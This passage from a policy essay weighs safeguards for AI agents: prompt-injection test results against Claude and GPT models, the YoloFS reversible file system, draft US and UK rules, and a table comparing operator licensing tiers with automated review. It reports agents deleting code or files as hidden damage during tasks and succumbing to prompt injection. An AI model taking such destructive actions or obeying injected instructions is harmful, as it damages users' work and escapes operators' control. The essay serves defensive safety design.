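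Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer had little left to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19 per cent succeeded when the model had full access and 6 per cent when it ran with OpenAI's automated reviewer. A reviewer therefore helps most when the model is easy to mislead, and making the model more resistant can prevent more attacks than adding a reviewer.

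### Changes that the operator can undo

Another approach lets the agent make mistakes but keeps them from becoming permanent. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes separately from the real files. The agent can edit or delete as usual, and after each command it sees a list of what changed and can return to an earlier version. Only the user can apply the changes to the real files.

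The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 small coding projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a program that should only have checked the code for errors also deleted some of it. Without YoloFS, Claude Code did the damage in ten projects and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job, as when a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original. The user could still reject the changes in all three.

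But the experiment didn't test whether users would reject them. Someone who approves nearly every permission prompt might accept a list of changes just as quickly. Users might review the list more carefully, though, because it shows which files changed, whereas a prompt often shows only an obscure command. YoloFS also required fewer decisions, averaging 0.4 per task on 112 routine tasks, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with about the same success rate.

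A system like YoloFS could make many accidents with files reversible. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of public reports, overwriting and deletion made up 83 per cent of the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks. The other 17 per cent were leaks of passwords and other secrets, which nobody can undo, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent opens a sensitive file for the first time.

It also protects only files on the user's own computer. It could not have recalled a sent email or restored the PocketOS database, which was on another company's servers. Email and hosting services would need their own delays, like the one Railway added after the deletion.

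### Rules that bind providers

Governments could require the companies that supply agents to include such safeguards, as the US required carmakers to include stability control. There are far fewer companies than operators, so the rules would be easier to enforce. Software also changes much faster than cars. IIHS's *Life-saving benefits of ESC continue to accrue* cites a forecast that stability control would not be available on 95 per cent of registered vehicles until 2032. By contrast, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans a week after announcing it.

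US Senator Mark Warner released a draft of the AI AGENT Act in June 2026. It would create a federal register of trusted agents, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation* (2026). DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) explains that providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could act for users, keep records of each agent's actions, and show those records to the user. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules.

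Warner's draft bill would not require users to pass any kind of test. Much of it concerns competition, since it would require online platforms with at least 50 million American users to open their services to rival agents. It defines agents by how they interact with those platforms, so it would not cover an agent that only edits files on a laptop. Warner had not formally introduced the bill when DLA Piper wrote about it in July.

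The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing law. In November 2026 it published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. A company may need authorisation if its agent moves money, arranges loans or makes investment decisions rather than only giving information. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company isn't exempt just because it calls itself a technology provider. This licence is for the company, and its customers don't need one.

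Financial firms remain responsible for the AI they use, even if another company built it. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) adds that firms should work out how to tell when they are dealing with an agent and what the customer has allowed it to do. The FCA also asks them to consider whether to accept payments that an agent has ordered. A bank that refused or capped such payments would limit the damage whether or not the operator was careful.

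The bank would first have to recognise the agent, as with a licence check. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a review for the FCA suggested that the agent and the person behind it should have separate digital identities, and that consumers should be able to give agents limited authority and withdraw it. But the UK doesn't yet define an agent's identity, so this remains an aim.

Governments can also revise rules for manufacturers before the compliance deadline. In 2024 NHTSA required automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. By March 2026 the government was preparing to propose changes to that rule, according to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Downloaded AI models would also escape rules for manufacturers, much as they would escape a licence.

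### What built-in limits leave to the operator

Supporters of licensing can reply that people switch safeguards off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. The MITRE study recorded only whether a car left the factory with emergency braking, so its 49 per cent figure already accounts for drivers who had turned it off. But the results for YoloFS and Apollo's attacks depend on the safeguard running.

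People are more likely to switch off a safeguard that annoys them. Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks altogether. People should leave a safeguard on longer if it rarely interrupts harmless work, though some will always want to turn it off.

A stronger reply is that some harm comes from the task the user requested. Automated review compares an action with what the user wanted, so it may allow a harmful action that the user clearly requested. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to send reminders to the wrong list of customers, every email matches the instruction. Anthropic's figures of 6.3 and 2.4 per cent exclude harm that users explicitly requested, so they can't show whether auto mode reduces it. Some limits apply whatever the user wants. Auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination, and organisations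 can add their own bans, but bans work only for dangers that someone has foreseen.

People may also take more risks when they feel protected. The crash figures for stability control already reflect any faster driving it encouraged, and crashes still fell. Drivers often don't notice the system working, so they have little reason to rely on it. An operator who chooses auto mode knows something is checking the agent, and may respond more like the drivers who grew distracted while using partial automation.

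Some evidence suggests that protected operators do more work. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed code changes), though more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase, it would be too small to cancel a large fall in risk. If risk per task fell by 62 per cent, as the flagged sessions suggest at face value, 25 per cent more tasks would still leave total harm 52 per cent lower.

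A shift towards more dangerous tasks would be more worrying. Someone who trusts the reviewer might let an agent work on a live system overnight, something they would never have done before. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so it doesn't treat the reviewer as a complete replacement for the operator.

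### Who may switch a safeguard off?

Tiers and built-in limits can work together if only experienced operators may turn a safeguard off. We can illustrate the possible effect with the earlier example, in which novices cause 15 incidents and experienced operators cause 10. Suppose automated review halves the risk of every task it covers, and people switch it off for a quarter of their tasks.

| Scheme | Total incidents |
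|---|---|
| No scheme | 25 |
| Certification test | 24.25 |
| Tiers, if novices do the barred tasks later at experienced risk | 21 |
| Automated review that anyone may switch off | 15.6 |
| Automated review that only experienced operators may switch off | 13.75 |
| Automated review that nobody may switch off | 12.5 |

The halving is a guess, but the ranking doesn't depend on it much. Even if anyone could switch automated review off, it would prevent more incidents than tiers as long as it cut the risk of the tasks it covered by more than 21 per cent. This is because it also covers experienced operators, who cause two-fifths of the incidents in the example.

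Incidents are fewest when no one can switch the reviewer off, but the table doesn't count the useful work that the reviewer blocks by mistake. A security tester or someone repairing a broken database may have good reason to run a command that looks destructive. Letting only experienced operators switch the reviewer off keeps that work possible but adds 1.25 incidents.

Employers can already do part of this. They can make auto mode the default for the whole organisation, as Garner Health did for its 550 employees, and add to the actions that the reviewer must always block. Adding tiers would also require the harness to identify each user. A system like YoloFS could hold tier 1 operators' changes until a colleague accepted them, while tier 2 operators could accept their own. A tier 3 operator could switch off the reviewer, but only for one task, and the harness would record who did it and why.

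Operators would then need a licence only to remove a protection, and anyone could run an agent with the protections on. The bookkeeper could start sending reminders on the first day without taking a test. The employer would need to assess only the few people who work without the protections, so it could test them with planted errors instead of an online exam.
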